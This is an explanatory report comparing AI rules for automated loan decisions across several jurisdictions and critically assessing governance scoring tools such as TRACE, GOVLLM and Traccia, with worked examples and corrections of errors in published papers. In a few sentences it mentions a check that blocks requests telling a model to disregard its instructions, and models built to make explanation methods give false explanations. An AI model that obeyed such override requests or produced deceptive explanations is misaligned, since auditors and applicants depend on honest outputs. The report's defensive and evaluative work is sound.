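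The Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's 2024 law. It argued that requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

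In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect rules for deployers, so the bank's duties in Colorado would survive, but the vendor's duty to disclose known risks might not. One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people more than federal law does.

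Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that none of the past year's main attempts to block state rules was a statute. Companies therefore have to prepare for the state rules to apply in January, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay Colorado's.

### The UK allows what the EU restricts

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22's restrictions on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed them from February 2026. A UK bank can now let software refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary for the contract or asking for explicit consent. It still needs a lawful ground for using the data, but its legitimate interests can be enough. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

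In exchange, the bank must tell the applicant about the automated decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The EU requires the same safeguards for some automated decisions, but it adds them to a ban, whereas the UK relies on them as the main protection.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act sets no test of what the person must do. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

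The change makes a token reviewer less valuable to the bank. A bank in the EU might hire a clerk to confirm refusals in the hope of escaping a ban, whereas a bank in the UK can automate refusals openly as long as it provides proper reviews when people object. Applicants who don't object are worse off, because software can now lawfully refuse them without anyone looking at the file.

UK applicants also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when they interpret this right, but the judgment does not bind them.

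### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and is the closest of the six to the EU's approach. Its "high-impact" category covers AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, including AI used for loan screening. A company must check in advance whether its AI falls into this category, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its classification.

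Operators of high-impact AI must plan how to manage risks and protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep documents that prove they took these measures. As far as is technically feasible, they must also be able to explain the results and the main criteria behind them, and outline the training data. The feasibility limit could help a vendor whose model is hard to interpret, whereas the Court of Justice refused to accept complexity as an excuse under the GDPR.

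The duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A bank that only uses a bought-in model for its own decisions may count as a "user". The duties would then fall on the vendor, and an applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation under this Act. The Personal Information Protection Act separately lets people seek an explanation of fully automated decisions or, in some cases, refuse them.

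Penalties are small by European standards. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The Act is in force, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which has not ended as of December 2026.

### Canada turns answers into a score

Canada has no general AI law. A federal bill died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor, according to *SCITUS*, a compliance framework from a Canadian vendor (Etemad, 2026). Private banks are therefore governed by privacy and provincial law. In Quebec, for instance, people can ask for the main factors behind a fully automated decision and put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

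Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which bases their duties on a numerical score. The government amended the Directive in 2025 and set a deadline of 24 June 2026 for older systems to comply. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. For example, if a department used software to score applications for roof-repair grants, the Directive would still cover the system even if an officer signed each refusal.

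The score comes from a questionnaire that the department fills in at the design stage and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The categories worth the most risk points are data (55) and impact on people and the environment (52). The remaining risk points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

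The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. If the mitigation points reach at least 80% of their maximum, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise, leave it as it is.
3. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose the roof-repair system gets 90 risk points. How its level changes depends on the other answers:

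| Risk points | Mitigation points | Calculation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 61 (79%) | 90 ÷ 169 = 53% | III |
| 90 | 62 (81%) | 90 × 0.85 ÷ 169 = 45% | II |

A single mitigation point changes the level and therefore the department's duties. Under the Directive's 2023 text, software may refuse applicants on its own at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The department can launch a Level I or II system without approval from the deputy head (its top official) or the Treasury Board, but a Level III system needs the deputy head's approval and a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's.

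Peer review is required from Level II upward, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 text requires at least one qualified expert, such as a university researcher or a specialist contractor, and at least two at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal also meets the peer review requirement.

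The duty to explain decisions also increases with the level. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it must send a plain-language explanation to each person it refuses, without waiting for a request. These duties are in addition to any explanation that other laws require.

The 15% reduction for mitigation moves a system from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%, and it can never lower a system by two levels. Carrying out the measures the Directive requires for a level doesn't change that level unless the department completes a new assessment.

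### What self-scoring can miss

The official responsible for the programme is normally also responsible for the assessment. This person knows the system well, but may want to launch it on time and without paying people to make every decision. During an earlier review of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recorded stakeholders' calls for stronger oversight of automated decisions and for better assessments that are easier to find. In November 2024, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to approve the assessment as well as complete it. Departments now have to do this, but approval within the same department is a limited check on an overly optimistic assessment.

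The scoring rules cause problems even when officials answer honestly. Under the instructions, an official who does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. If the department in the example did not know the answers that accounted for six of its 90 risk points, its raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the system would drop to Level II because the department knew less about it. The same rule lowers the mitigation score, but that makes no difference to a department that would not have reached 80% anyway.

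Adding the points also lets low scores in some areas offset a severe impact in another. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no other points, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That puts it at Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the decision. Such a system is unlikely, because almost any real one would also score points for its data or algorithm, but a minimum level for the most harmful decisions would rule out this result.

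The 80% threshold has a similar weakness. Departments earn mitigation points for consultations, data quality, audit trails and privacy safeguards, and a department with enough points can avoid the requirement to have a person decide. These measures are worth having, but they don't necessarily help an applicant whose payslip the software misread. Under the AI Act, by contrast, good safeguards don't take a credit model out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on what the model is for.

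Canada requires departments to publish their final results, a safeguard that the EU's system lacks for most private companies. Journalists or grant applicants can read the answers and dispute them, although they cannot easily check an answer about data that only the department holds. Peer reviewers are better placed to check such answers, but a system does not go through peer review if the department's own answers place it in Level I.

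## How does a governance scoring layer work?

A bank that refuses 400 loans a day can't give every applicant a half-hour review. A governance scoring layer is meant to find the refusals that most need one. Developers published several such tools in 2026, and most follow the same basic steps. They differ in whether they score single decisions or whole systems, and in whether a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. So far there is little evidence that any of them refers the right cases to people.

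### From signals to action

Suppose the bank places a scoring layer between the credit model and its loan software. Suppose also that the roof-loan applicant takes home €3,500 a month, but the software that reads payslips misread the 3 as a 2. The model used €2,500 and returned a score of 540. With the correct income, the existing repayments of €1,100 would have been 31% of income instead of 44%, and the score would have been 603, just above the cut-off.

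The layer would deal with the refusal in six steps:

1. It collects signals: the log entry, the model's inputs and output, and perhaps a second reading of the payslip by different software.
2. It scores each criterion, for example 1.00 for a complete record and 0.20 for an income figure that does not match the payslip.
3. It combines the scores into a total, or into a list of passes and failures.
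4. It compares the result with an escalation threshold that the bank has chosen.
5. It lets the refusal go out, blocks it or refers it to a loan officer.
6. It records the scores, the threshold and what the officer then did.

The layer's usefulness depends on what information it receives in the first step. If it receives only the model's own inputs, it will give a full score to a record with an income of €2,500 in the right field, even if that figure is false. It is then no more able to catch the error than an officer who reads the same file.

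The options at the fifth step vary. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an open-source tool that can also remove sensitive data from an action or slow the action down. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) uses a lighter form of referral for clear cases. It tested its system on 11 appeals over medical treatment that an insurer had refused. The system held six until a person had reviewed them. The other five went into a queue from which people check 10%, so each of those decisions had a 90% chance of taking effect without review. Reviewing all 11 would have been safer but would have saved the reviewers no work.

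### Scores for decisions and scores for systems

A company can use a score for a single decision to stop an individual refusal, and a score for a whole system to help decide whether to use the system and how closely to watch it. Canada's impact assessment is a system score that officials calculate from a questionnaire.

KYA gives each AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, a system score from 0 to 100 based on its settings. Some factors add up, such as the agent's powers to change records or run code. For data sensitivity, only the highest level counts, because an agent that handles medical records is not much riskier if it also handles office memos. Certain combinations of factors then multiply the total. An agent that scores 60 to 84 needs closer review, and one that scores 85 or more needs explicit approval.

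Quadri applies this to an invented bank, where an agent that reviews loan risks scores 77. The points for the four factors add up to 68, and the multiplier of 1.25 raises that to 85, which is in the top band. Unlisted deductions might explain the difference, but without knowing them, a bank following the example could not tell whether its agent needed approval. The weights come from governance literature, internal tests and expert judgement, and Quadri does not claim that they are the best.

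Microsoft has a similar design. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000, divided into five tiers, that changes with an agent's behaviour.

A company can also score groups of decisions. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tested this on content moderation at Reddit, where they work. They had a language model check whether each community's written rules supported another model's decisions to remove or approve posts. A community passed only if its rules supported at least 90% of the decisions and would have supported the opposite decision just as well in no more than 15% of cases. Software would decide alone in the communities that passed, and people would decide in the rest.

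The communities that passed accounted for 78.6% of 109,186 decisions. Unsupported decisions made up 5.66% of the whole set and 2.72% of the part that software would handle. O'Herlihy and Català report a risk reduction of 64.9%, but a fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a reduction of 52%. The test used past data, and Reddit had not deployed the method.

About 2,300 unsupported decisions would still have gone through, because nobody checks individual posts in a community that passes. Similarly, a bank that scored its loans by type would not check the misread payslip if roof loans did well as a group.

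### How an average hides a failed criterion

Suppose the bank's layer scores each refusal on four criteria and refers any refusal with a weighted average below 0.80. The weights here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score | Possible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| Similarity to the training data | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.60 |
| Quality of the explanation | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
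| Income matches the payslip | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.805 | |

The average is 0.805, so the refusal goes out. The layer detected the mismatch that made the refusal wrong, but high scores for record-keeping outweighed it. If every criterion had to reach the minimum in the last column, the layer would refer the case.

Better weights would help in this example but can't solve the problem in general. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that with any weighted average of two or more criteria, a system that completely fails a critical criterion can outscore one that does better on it. Lonkar would therefore use minimums to decide whether a system is acceptable, and averages only to rank the acceptable ones.

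Multiplying is a compromise between averaging and strict minimums. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. One low score pulls this total down further than it would an average. The refusal in the table would get 0.70 and go to an officer. But if the bank moved half the weight of the payslip check to the complete record, the refusal would get 0.82 and go out without review. The paper addresses this with blocking rules, which cap the total below the review threshold whenever a critical condition fails.

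Strict minimums have a drawback too, because they send some sound refusals to officers unnecessarily. If a layer has ten criteria and a sound refusal passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all ten only about 82% of the time. Out of 400 sound refusals a day, about 73 would go to officers, who would then have less time for the applicants who need them.

A few well-chosen minimums need not add much work. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) rated tasks in financial-services IT and included one such rule: a high score for compliance sensitivity overrides the average. The rule changed the rating of three tasks, or 2.4%. For the bank, a minimum makes sense for the payslip check, because the refusal can be wrong if that check fails. An unusual application is a weaker reason to override the average.

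### Where to set the threshold

Lonkar also gives a formula for when referral is worthwhile. Review has the lower expected cost if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the output is correct, *r* is the probability that the result is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error.

If a review costs €20, a wrong refusal costs €500 and 5% of cases are still wrong after review, the bank should refer every refusal that has less than a 91% chance of being correct. If its officers are rushed and 30% of reviewed cases are still wrong, the threshold falls to 66%. The formula assumes that the error rate after review, *r*, is the same for every case, although the cases that a layer refers are probably harder than average.

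The result also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it counts only its own lost profit, say €100, and leaves out what the refusal costs the applicant, the threshold falls from 91% to 75%. The bank then wrongly refuses more applicants, even though it has followed the formula correctly.

The formula requires a probability, but a governance score usually isn't one. The average of 0.805 in the table doesn't imply that 80.5% of such refusals are correct. The bank could have experts check a sample of refusals at each score level to find out what share are correct. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison before a company lets automated scores block anything.

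Scores from language models can also change from one run to the next. O'Herlihy and Català ran their checking model 1,000 times on each of 100 moderation cases, half of them chosen because the verdict tended to flip. In 44 of the 100 cases, the model found the decision unsupported in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of runs. A bank with such a layer might therefore refer one application for review and let the decision on an identical one go out.

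### TRACE and explainability debt

TRACE scores a system by how many of its decisions the company could explain if someone asked. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls the shortfall "Explainability Debt" and measures it with seven instruments. Five formulas do most of the work:

- Explanation quality: *Q* = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability.
- Explainability Debt Score (EDS): the number of sampled decisions whose *Q* is too low, divided by the number sampled. The minimum *Q* in the case study is 0.75.
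- Trend: EDS = *a* + *b* × week. The line reaches the limit of 0.25 in week (0.25 − *a*) ÷ *b*.
- Critical check: 1 if every sampled decision in a high-risk category has a *Q* of at least 0.90, and otherwise 0.
- Risk score: *w*₁ × EDS ÷ 0.25 + *w*₂ × (1 − the lowest critical check) + *w*₃ × *b* ÷ the alert level for *b*. A falling trend counts as zero.

Confidence measures how much of the variation in the model's predictions the top eight features in a SHAP explanation account for. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features. Stability measures how much the explanations of similar decisions change from week to week. If several explanation methods are available, the scoring layer uses the best *Q*.

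When the risk score reaches 1.0, the high-risk decisions go to people and the company has to choose a remedy. It can restrict what the system decides, add explanations, retrain the model or replace it with a simpler one. The remaining instruments trace the cause to changes in the input data and collect experts' monthly ratings of explanations.

The quality score *Q* is a weighted average, so high confidence and stability can make up for low agreement. Pathak writes that explanations which contradict each other are a governance failure regardless of the confidence in each one, and sets 0.7 as the threshold for agreement. But an explanation with 0.85 for confidence, 0.50 for agreement and 0.90 for stability gets a *Q* of 0.755 and passes. The formula also doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong, especially if someone has built the model to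 make them produce false explanations.

### Checking the fraud-detection case

Pathak reports a twelve-month case study of a fraud detector that handled 50,000 financial transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Each week, the study scored the explanations of 500 decisions. Accuracy stayed stable while the EDS rose:

| Week | EDS | Check on transactions above $10,000 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | Pass | Launch |
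| 13 | 0.14 | Pass | |
| 26 | 0.17 | Pass | Trend alert |
| 39 | 0.20 | Fail | Escalation |
| 42 | 0.19 | Fail | Company restricts the system |
| 52 | 0.23 | Fail | Regulatory audit |

Auditors then asked why the system had denied a particular transaction, and the company could not explain the denial to the required standard. Pathak concludes that the trend had made this failure predictable six months earlier, but the published figures do not support this.

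The slope is the clearest error. The EDS rose from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks, or about 0.0024 a week, but Pathak gives 0.008. At that rate, the EDS would have reached 0.52 by the audit.

The forecast also doesn't match the figures. Pathak says that in week 26 the trend pointed to a breach of the 0.25 limit in week 50. But the value was 0.17 in week 26, so it would reach the limit in week 36 if it rose by 0.008 a week, or around week 60 if it rose at the rate in the table.

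The figures do not show a breach either. The audit-day value of 0.23 is below the limit of 0.25, although the true value may have been above it, because a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Given that margin, the rise from 0.20 to 0.23 is too small to mean much, but the increase over the whole year is too large to be chance.

Pathak's most striking claim is that transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of volume but 78% of the debt, or 0.18 of the 0.23. The stated failure share in this group is 62%, and 12% of volume at 0.62 contributes only 0.07. To contribute 0.18, the group would need a failure share of 150%. The way the study chose its sample doesn't rescue the figure. It drew 40% of the sample from high-value transactions on purpose and the rest at random, so about 47% of the sample was high-value. At 0.62, that group alone would produce an EDS of 0.29, more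 than the total. (The text also gives the total for week 39 as 0.23, where the table has 0.20.)

The advice to report results by category still holds despite these errors. If 62% of high-value decisions fail and the overall failure rate is 23%, about 18% of the other decisions fail. A company that looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference.

The critical check has a different problem, because it requires all 100 sampled decisions to pass. If just 1% of decisions fail, the chance that a sample contains no failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. The result depends heavily on the size of the sample:

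| Decisions sampled | Chance of passing if 1% fail |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A company could therefore pass more often by checking fewer decisions. The check runs daily, and a system in which 1% of decisions fail would pass on all seven days of a week less than once in a thousand weeks. That makes the early passes in the case study surprising. In week 26, 17% of all decisions fell below the ordinary minimum of 0.75, yet every high-value decision met the stricter minimum of 0.90.

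Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lonkar calculates that 100 passes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. A better rule would set a maximum failure rate and require enough samples to support it. To show that fewer than 1% of decisions fail, at the same confidence level, the company would need 299 passes in a row.

Pathak says that a failed critical check triggers escalation whatever the overall EDS, but the risk score may not trigger it. Suppose the score's weights, which the paper doesn't give, are 0.4 for the EDS, 0.4 for the check and 0.2 for the trend. In week 39, the first two terms come to 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.72, so the score triggers escalation only if the trend is at least 1.4 times its alert level. Letting a failed critical check trigger escalation regardless of the score would fix this.

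Even when a trigger works, it only passes decisions to people. The company restricted the system in week 42. Ten weeks later, the EDS was higher and the critical check still failed.

### GOVLLM and its language-model judges

GOVLLM scores the text that language models write, so a bank might use it to check draft refusal letters. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes it as a way to measure compliance continuously instead of certifying it once. A company picks criteria such as transparency, data privacy and human oversight, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. Other language models act as judges and score each text from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

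The software uses the total of the weighted scores to choose the best model for a task. It excludes any model that falls below the minimum on any criterion, however high its total. This avoids the problem of the misread payslip, provided the judges notice the failure.

Dussert tested four small judges that run on a laptop. The test had 49 cases, each a prompt and a response with four yes-or-no questions about compliance, and compared the judges' answers with expected ones. Each judge answered the questions in three different orders:

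| Judge | Agreement, original order | Agreement, average of three orders | Largest fall on one criterion after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 69.1% | 25 points |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 66.3% | 25 points |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 60.2% | 15 points |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | None |

Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy. No judge's average accuracy reached 70%, the threshold Dussert had set for reliability. The judge whose verdicts were unaffected by the order of the questions was also the least accurate. Its written reasons matched its verdicts 93% of the time, so a compliance officer reading them would often have found a consistent argument for the wrong answer.

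Giving each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. Dussert chose those judges using the same cases that produced the 72.6%, so agreement on new cases would probably be lower. Because each criterion had at most ten cases, Dussert puts the margin of error for each criterion at 15 to 30 points.

Larger models do better at a related task. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten leading models of the time rate 120 excerpts for compliance with the AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median for all but seven excerpts, though some models were more generous than the experts. A company that used such a model through an outside service would have to send its data to that service, which Dussert designed GOVLLM to avoid.

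GOVLLM's most original idea is its escalation rule. Most panels of judges settle disagreements by voting or averaging. Dussert would instead treat a wide spread between the judges' totals as a sign that the rules are unclear for that case, and send the case to a person. For example, if one judge rates a refusal letter as transparent and another does not, an officer should read the letter.

The rule is untested, and it can't work as described in normal operation because GOVLLM then assigns each criterion to a single judge, leaving no second score to compare. Several judges score the same text only in a separate test module. Comparing totals can also hide disagreement. If one judge gives a letter 1 for privacy and 0 for transparency, and another gives the reverse, equal weights produce a total of 0.5 for both. Comparing the scores criterion by criterion would solve this.

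A harder problem is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of bad letters and their errors are independent, all three miss the same bad letter once in 1,000 times. If they always err together, it happens once in ten, and the panel agrees every time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found errors so correlated that disagreement between models was an unreliable signal, and the best single judge did better than the panel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 83 confident errors on cases that three language models also scored, and the median of the three gave the same wrong answer in 82. Disagreement can still be a reason to refer a letter, but the bank would also need officers to read a random sample of the letters on which every judge agreed, because agreement is a poor reason to send a letter out unread.

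### Traccia and the evidence record

Traccia is mainly a tool for keeping records. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes its seven layers, which turn a program's activity into files for an auditor. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes the software. Traccia follows each request through the program and checks it against the policies of the company using it. If a check fails, Traccia logs a warning or blocks the request. Flagged cases go into a queue, where a person approves or rejects them and can add comments. Traccia then exports the activity, the incidents and the reviewers' decisions as one file with a hash.

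One example is a loan assistant built on a language model. Before a request reaches the model, one check blocks attempts to manipulate the model, such as a request to disregard its instructions. Another removes personal details such as email addresses. The model then makes a recommendation, which is recorded alongside a reviewer's decision.

The example shows the sequence but does not measure how often the checks miss something or raise a false alarm. Both checks examine the text of the request, not whether the recommendation is right, so a request with the misread income of €2,500 would pass both.

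## Which duties can a scoring layer help to meet, and which can it not?

A scoring layer is most useful for duties that require measurement over time, such as monitoring, and least useful where the law requires a reason or a judgement, such as the explanation a bank owes a refused applicant. No layer can meet a whole duty alone, because the AI Act makes the vendor or the bank responsible for each duty, and every duty includes work that a score can't measure. The table assumes that the bank's layer checks each refusal and sends doubtful ones to a loan officer.

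| Duty | What the layer can supply | What is still missing | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Error rates and warnings for risks that someone chose to score | A search for other risks, changes to the design, and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | Vendor |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Dated test results for each version | The design, the origin of the data and the vendor's assumptions | Vendor |
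| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Its own scores, flags and referrals, with times | The model's version, inputs and outputs, and long enough retention | Vendor builds the logging; each keeps the logs it controls |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Recent figures on where the model does badly | Instructions on the model's purpose, limits and output | Vendor |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26(2)) | A queue of doubtful cases, and a hold on each until someone decides | Controls to override and stop the model; competent people with time and authority | Vendor for the controls, bank for the people |
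| Monitoring (Articles 26(5) and 72) | Trends in scores, inputs and overrides | Repayment results, errors among unflagged cases, and action on the findings | Vendor and bank |
| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86, GDPR) | A check that a letter is complete and its figures are right | The actual grounds for the refusal, including the officer's | Bank, with information from the vendor |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Figures on which groups the model refuses most | An assessment of possible harm before first use, and plans for oversight and complaints | Bank |

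### Risk management and oversight

Article 9 sets the order in which the vendor must deal with risks. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, the vendor must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Control measures are for the risks it cannot eliminate. A layer that refers doubtful payslips to an officer is a control measure. If the payslip reader is part of the vendor's system and the vendor could stop it from misreading a 3 as a 2, adding a layer does not remove the need to fix the reader.

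Someone must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A scoring layer might show that 4% of decisions are wrong, but whether that is acceptable depends on whom the errors harm and how badly. The layer also measures only the criteria that someone thought to include.

A scoring layer can help with oversight by bringing the right cases to a person, but it can't make that person review them well. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a governance layer for robots in simulation. Its approval gate blocked every riskier request that lacked a person's approval, and all of those requests went ahead when the gate was off. However, the software generated the approvals at random, and no people took part. The result is evidence that the gate works, which an authority might want under Article 14, but the test didn't measure how well a person would decide which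 requests to approve.

In the same simulation, the layer stopped 96% of unauthorised actions before they began but detected only 61% of the violations that arose while a task was under way. Qin and colleagues also point out that the layer itself can crash, and theirs then halts everything. If a bank did the same, every application would wait until someone restarted the layer. If the bank instead let decisions through during a crash, it would send out unchecked refusals. Passing the applications to loan officers is probably better than either.

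### Logs, explanations and impact assessments

A score cannot replace a record of events, because many different refusals can receive the same total of 0.805. The layer can still usefully log its own actions. In the case of the misread payslip, its log would show that the payslip check scored 0.20 and that the refusal went out anyway. That entry would help an investigator a great deal.

If the layer is part of the high-risk system, its automatic records probably have to be kept for at least six months. GOVLLM, the tool that uses language models as judges, holds its scores in a temporary store for seven days and sends a copy to a separate tracing tool. A bank with a similar design would have to make sure that the copy in the tracing tool is kept for the required period.

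An applicant can't learn from a governance score of 0.81 why the bank refused the loan. The scoring layer could help by checking that the bank's letter mentions every kind of data the model used, or by rerunning the model to confirm that repayments of €800 would have produced a credit score of 600. But if the officer refused because of a doubt about the applicant's job, the layer can't identify that reason unless the officer records it.

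The layer can contribute little to the initial impact assessment, because the bank must complete it before using the model. The bank could run the model and the layer on old applications to see whom they would have refused, but this would not show whether those people could have borrowed elsewhere or how a refusal would have affected them. The layer becomes more useful later, since the bank must update the assessment when circumstances change.

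To compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, the bank needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the AI Omnibus, now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Previously, only providers could do this. One condition is that no other party receives the data or has access to them. A bank that sent applicants' ethnicity to an outside company's scoring service would probably breach this condition, so a fairness check may have to run on the bank's own computers.

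### The case for continuous scores

The strongest argument for scoring layers is that compliance can change after an audit. Dussert uses "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that once passed an assessment still complies. The criticism is fair even when nobody has changed the system. If more self-employed people start applying for loans, a model that the vendor tested mostly on salaried employees will make more mistakes. An auditor who visits every January could take eleven months to find a fault that begins in February, whereas weekly figures might reveal it by March.

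Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires monitoring after the sale. Under Article 20, a vendor with reason to think its model does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A falling score can give the vendor such a reason. A company that installs a scoring layer therefore can't ignore the results, and its records may later prove when it first had grounds to act.

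A measure that Pathak includes in TRACE, the framework for "explainability debt", shows both the value and the difficulty of this kind of monitoring. The population stability index compares the make-up of current cases with that of earlier ones. For each group, the software subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the results. If the self-employed rise from 10% to 20% of applicants, the index is

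(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

Pathak investigates a change when the index exceeds 0.20. At that threshold, the share of applicants who are self-employed could double without anyone investigating, although the model is least reliable for them. If their share tripled to 30%, the index would be 0.27. Lowering the threshold would give the bank an earlier warning, but also more false alarms.

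### Scores as evidence of a substantial modification

Scores can also help settle whether an updated model is still the one the vendor assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital system that ranks emergency patients. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new explanation module. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment.

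Ferrario proposes describing a system by its function, a list of commitments about how it should perform, and a measurement of how well it meets them. If the vendor declares all three at the start and measures again after each update, outsiders can check a claim that nothing important has changed. Ferrario offers this as a way of thinking about audits and says it is not a validated compliance procedure.

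For the credit model, the vendor could test each version on past borrowers who are known to have repaid, and declare in advance how many of them the model may wrongly refuse. These figures are invented:

| Reliable borrowers the model would refuse | Declared limit | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Self-employed | 10% | 9% | 14% |

Version 3.2 is better overall. A vendor that published only the first row could present the retraining as routine maintenance. The second row makes that difficult, because the model now exceeds a limit the vendor itself declared. The breach gives an authority something specific to ask about, though it does not settle whether the update was a substantial modification. Without the declaration, the authority would have only the vendor's word that the update was minor.

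The example also suggests that the vendor should publish the separate commitments, not just one overall level. Ferrario's level combines many requirements into a single signal, so it can hide a decline for the self-employed, just as an average can hide a failed payslip check.

Ferrario's test and the law also differ when performance falls even though nobody has changed the system. Under Ferrario's test, a system whose level differs between two times may no longer count as the same system. In law, a substantial modification requires a change to the system, so a model that deteriorates because its applicants have changed has not been substantially modified. The vendor would have to address the decline through monitoring and corrective action.

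Comparable metrics could help buyers too. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers face-recognition systems to two airports. The systems are equally accurate, but the vendor charges much more for the faster one and justifies the price with its own index of "system operational adequacy". Whether the two count as the same system depends on whether speed is among the commitments. A vendor that writes its own index can make almost any product look distinctive, so declared metrics are far more useful if every vendor measures them in the same way. The harmonised standards could supply common measurement methods.

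### Errors in published mappings

Developers of governance tools often publish a table that matches each feature to an article of the AI Act. These tables look authoritative, and a busy compliance team might copy one into its files. Several of the entries are wrong:

| Tool | Claim | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Articles 13, 14 and 17 have applied since 2 August 2026 | They apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems |
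| TRACE | Article 13 entitles individuals to explanations | Article 13 is about information for deployers |
| TRACE | The high-risk rules cover its fraud detector | Point 5(b) excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud |
| TRACE | Article 14(5) is about overriding outputs | That is Article 14(4)(d); Article 14(5) requires two people to verify biometric matches |
| TRACE | Article 17(1)(f) is about post-market monitoring | That is Article 17(1)(h); point (f) is about data management |
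| TRACE | Article 26(5) is about logging | Deployers' duty to keep logs is in Article 26(6); Article 26(5) is about monitoring |
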